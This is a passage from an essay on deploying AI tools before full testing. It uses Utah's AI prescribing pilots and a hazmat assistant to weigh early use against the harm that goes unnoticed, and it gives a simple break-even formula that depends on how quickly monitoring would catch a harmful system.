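Each year of testing delays a system that might help people. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that human surgeons make many mistakes, so a robot of only moderate reliability would often reduce the risk to patients. Utah makes a similar case for its pilots. The state says up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health care, and a flawed renewal service may be better for them than none.

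This is a good argument for comparing a system with the actual alternative, an overworked person with a book, rather than with perfection. Tests are still needed to show whether a particular system is better than that person.

A rough calculation shows what the dispute depends on. Suppose a hazmat assistant would prevent 20 wrong decisions a year if it works, but would cause 30 extra ones if it turns out to be harmful. Testing it for a year before use gives up the 20 if it works. Using it at once risks 30 a year until someone notices the harm. If q is the probability that it is harmful and T is the number of years before anyone notices, using it at once is better when:

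20(1 − q) > 30Tq

Early use makes sense as long as q is below 40% if reviewers would notice the harm within a year, but q has to be below about 12% if the harm would go unnoticed for five years. Good monitoring therefore reduces how much proof a service needs in advance, as long as the service can switch the system off in practice.

Some critics of Utah's pilots, including Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania, don't necessarily oppose AI prescribing but want it to meet standards comparable to those for human doctors, Sunil reports. That sounds fair, but new doctors don't have to handle 2,995 cases without a mistake. Licensing boards can ask for less because they have long experience of earlier doctors with much the same training. For software, Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted way to measure whether a new product is similar enough to an old one for the old one's record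 to apply. A new language model may also differ from the last in ways that even its developer hasn't discovered.

The objection is strongest for tools whose mistakes are noticed quickly, such as one that finds an ERG page and shows it to the commander. It is much weaker for a system that names an unknown gas. Incidents involving unknown gases are so rare that a fire service could use a harmful system for years before it had enough cases to notice the harm.
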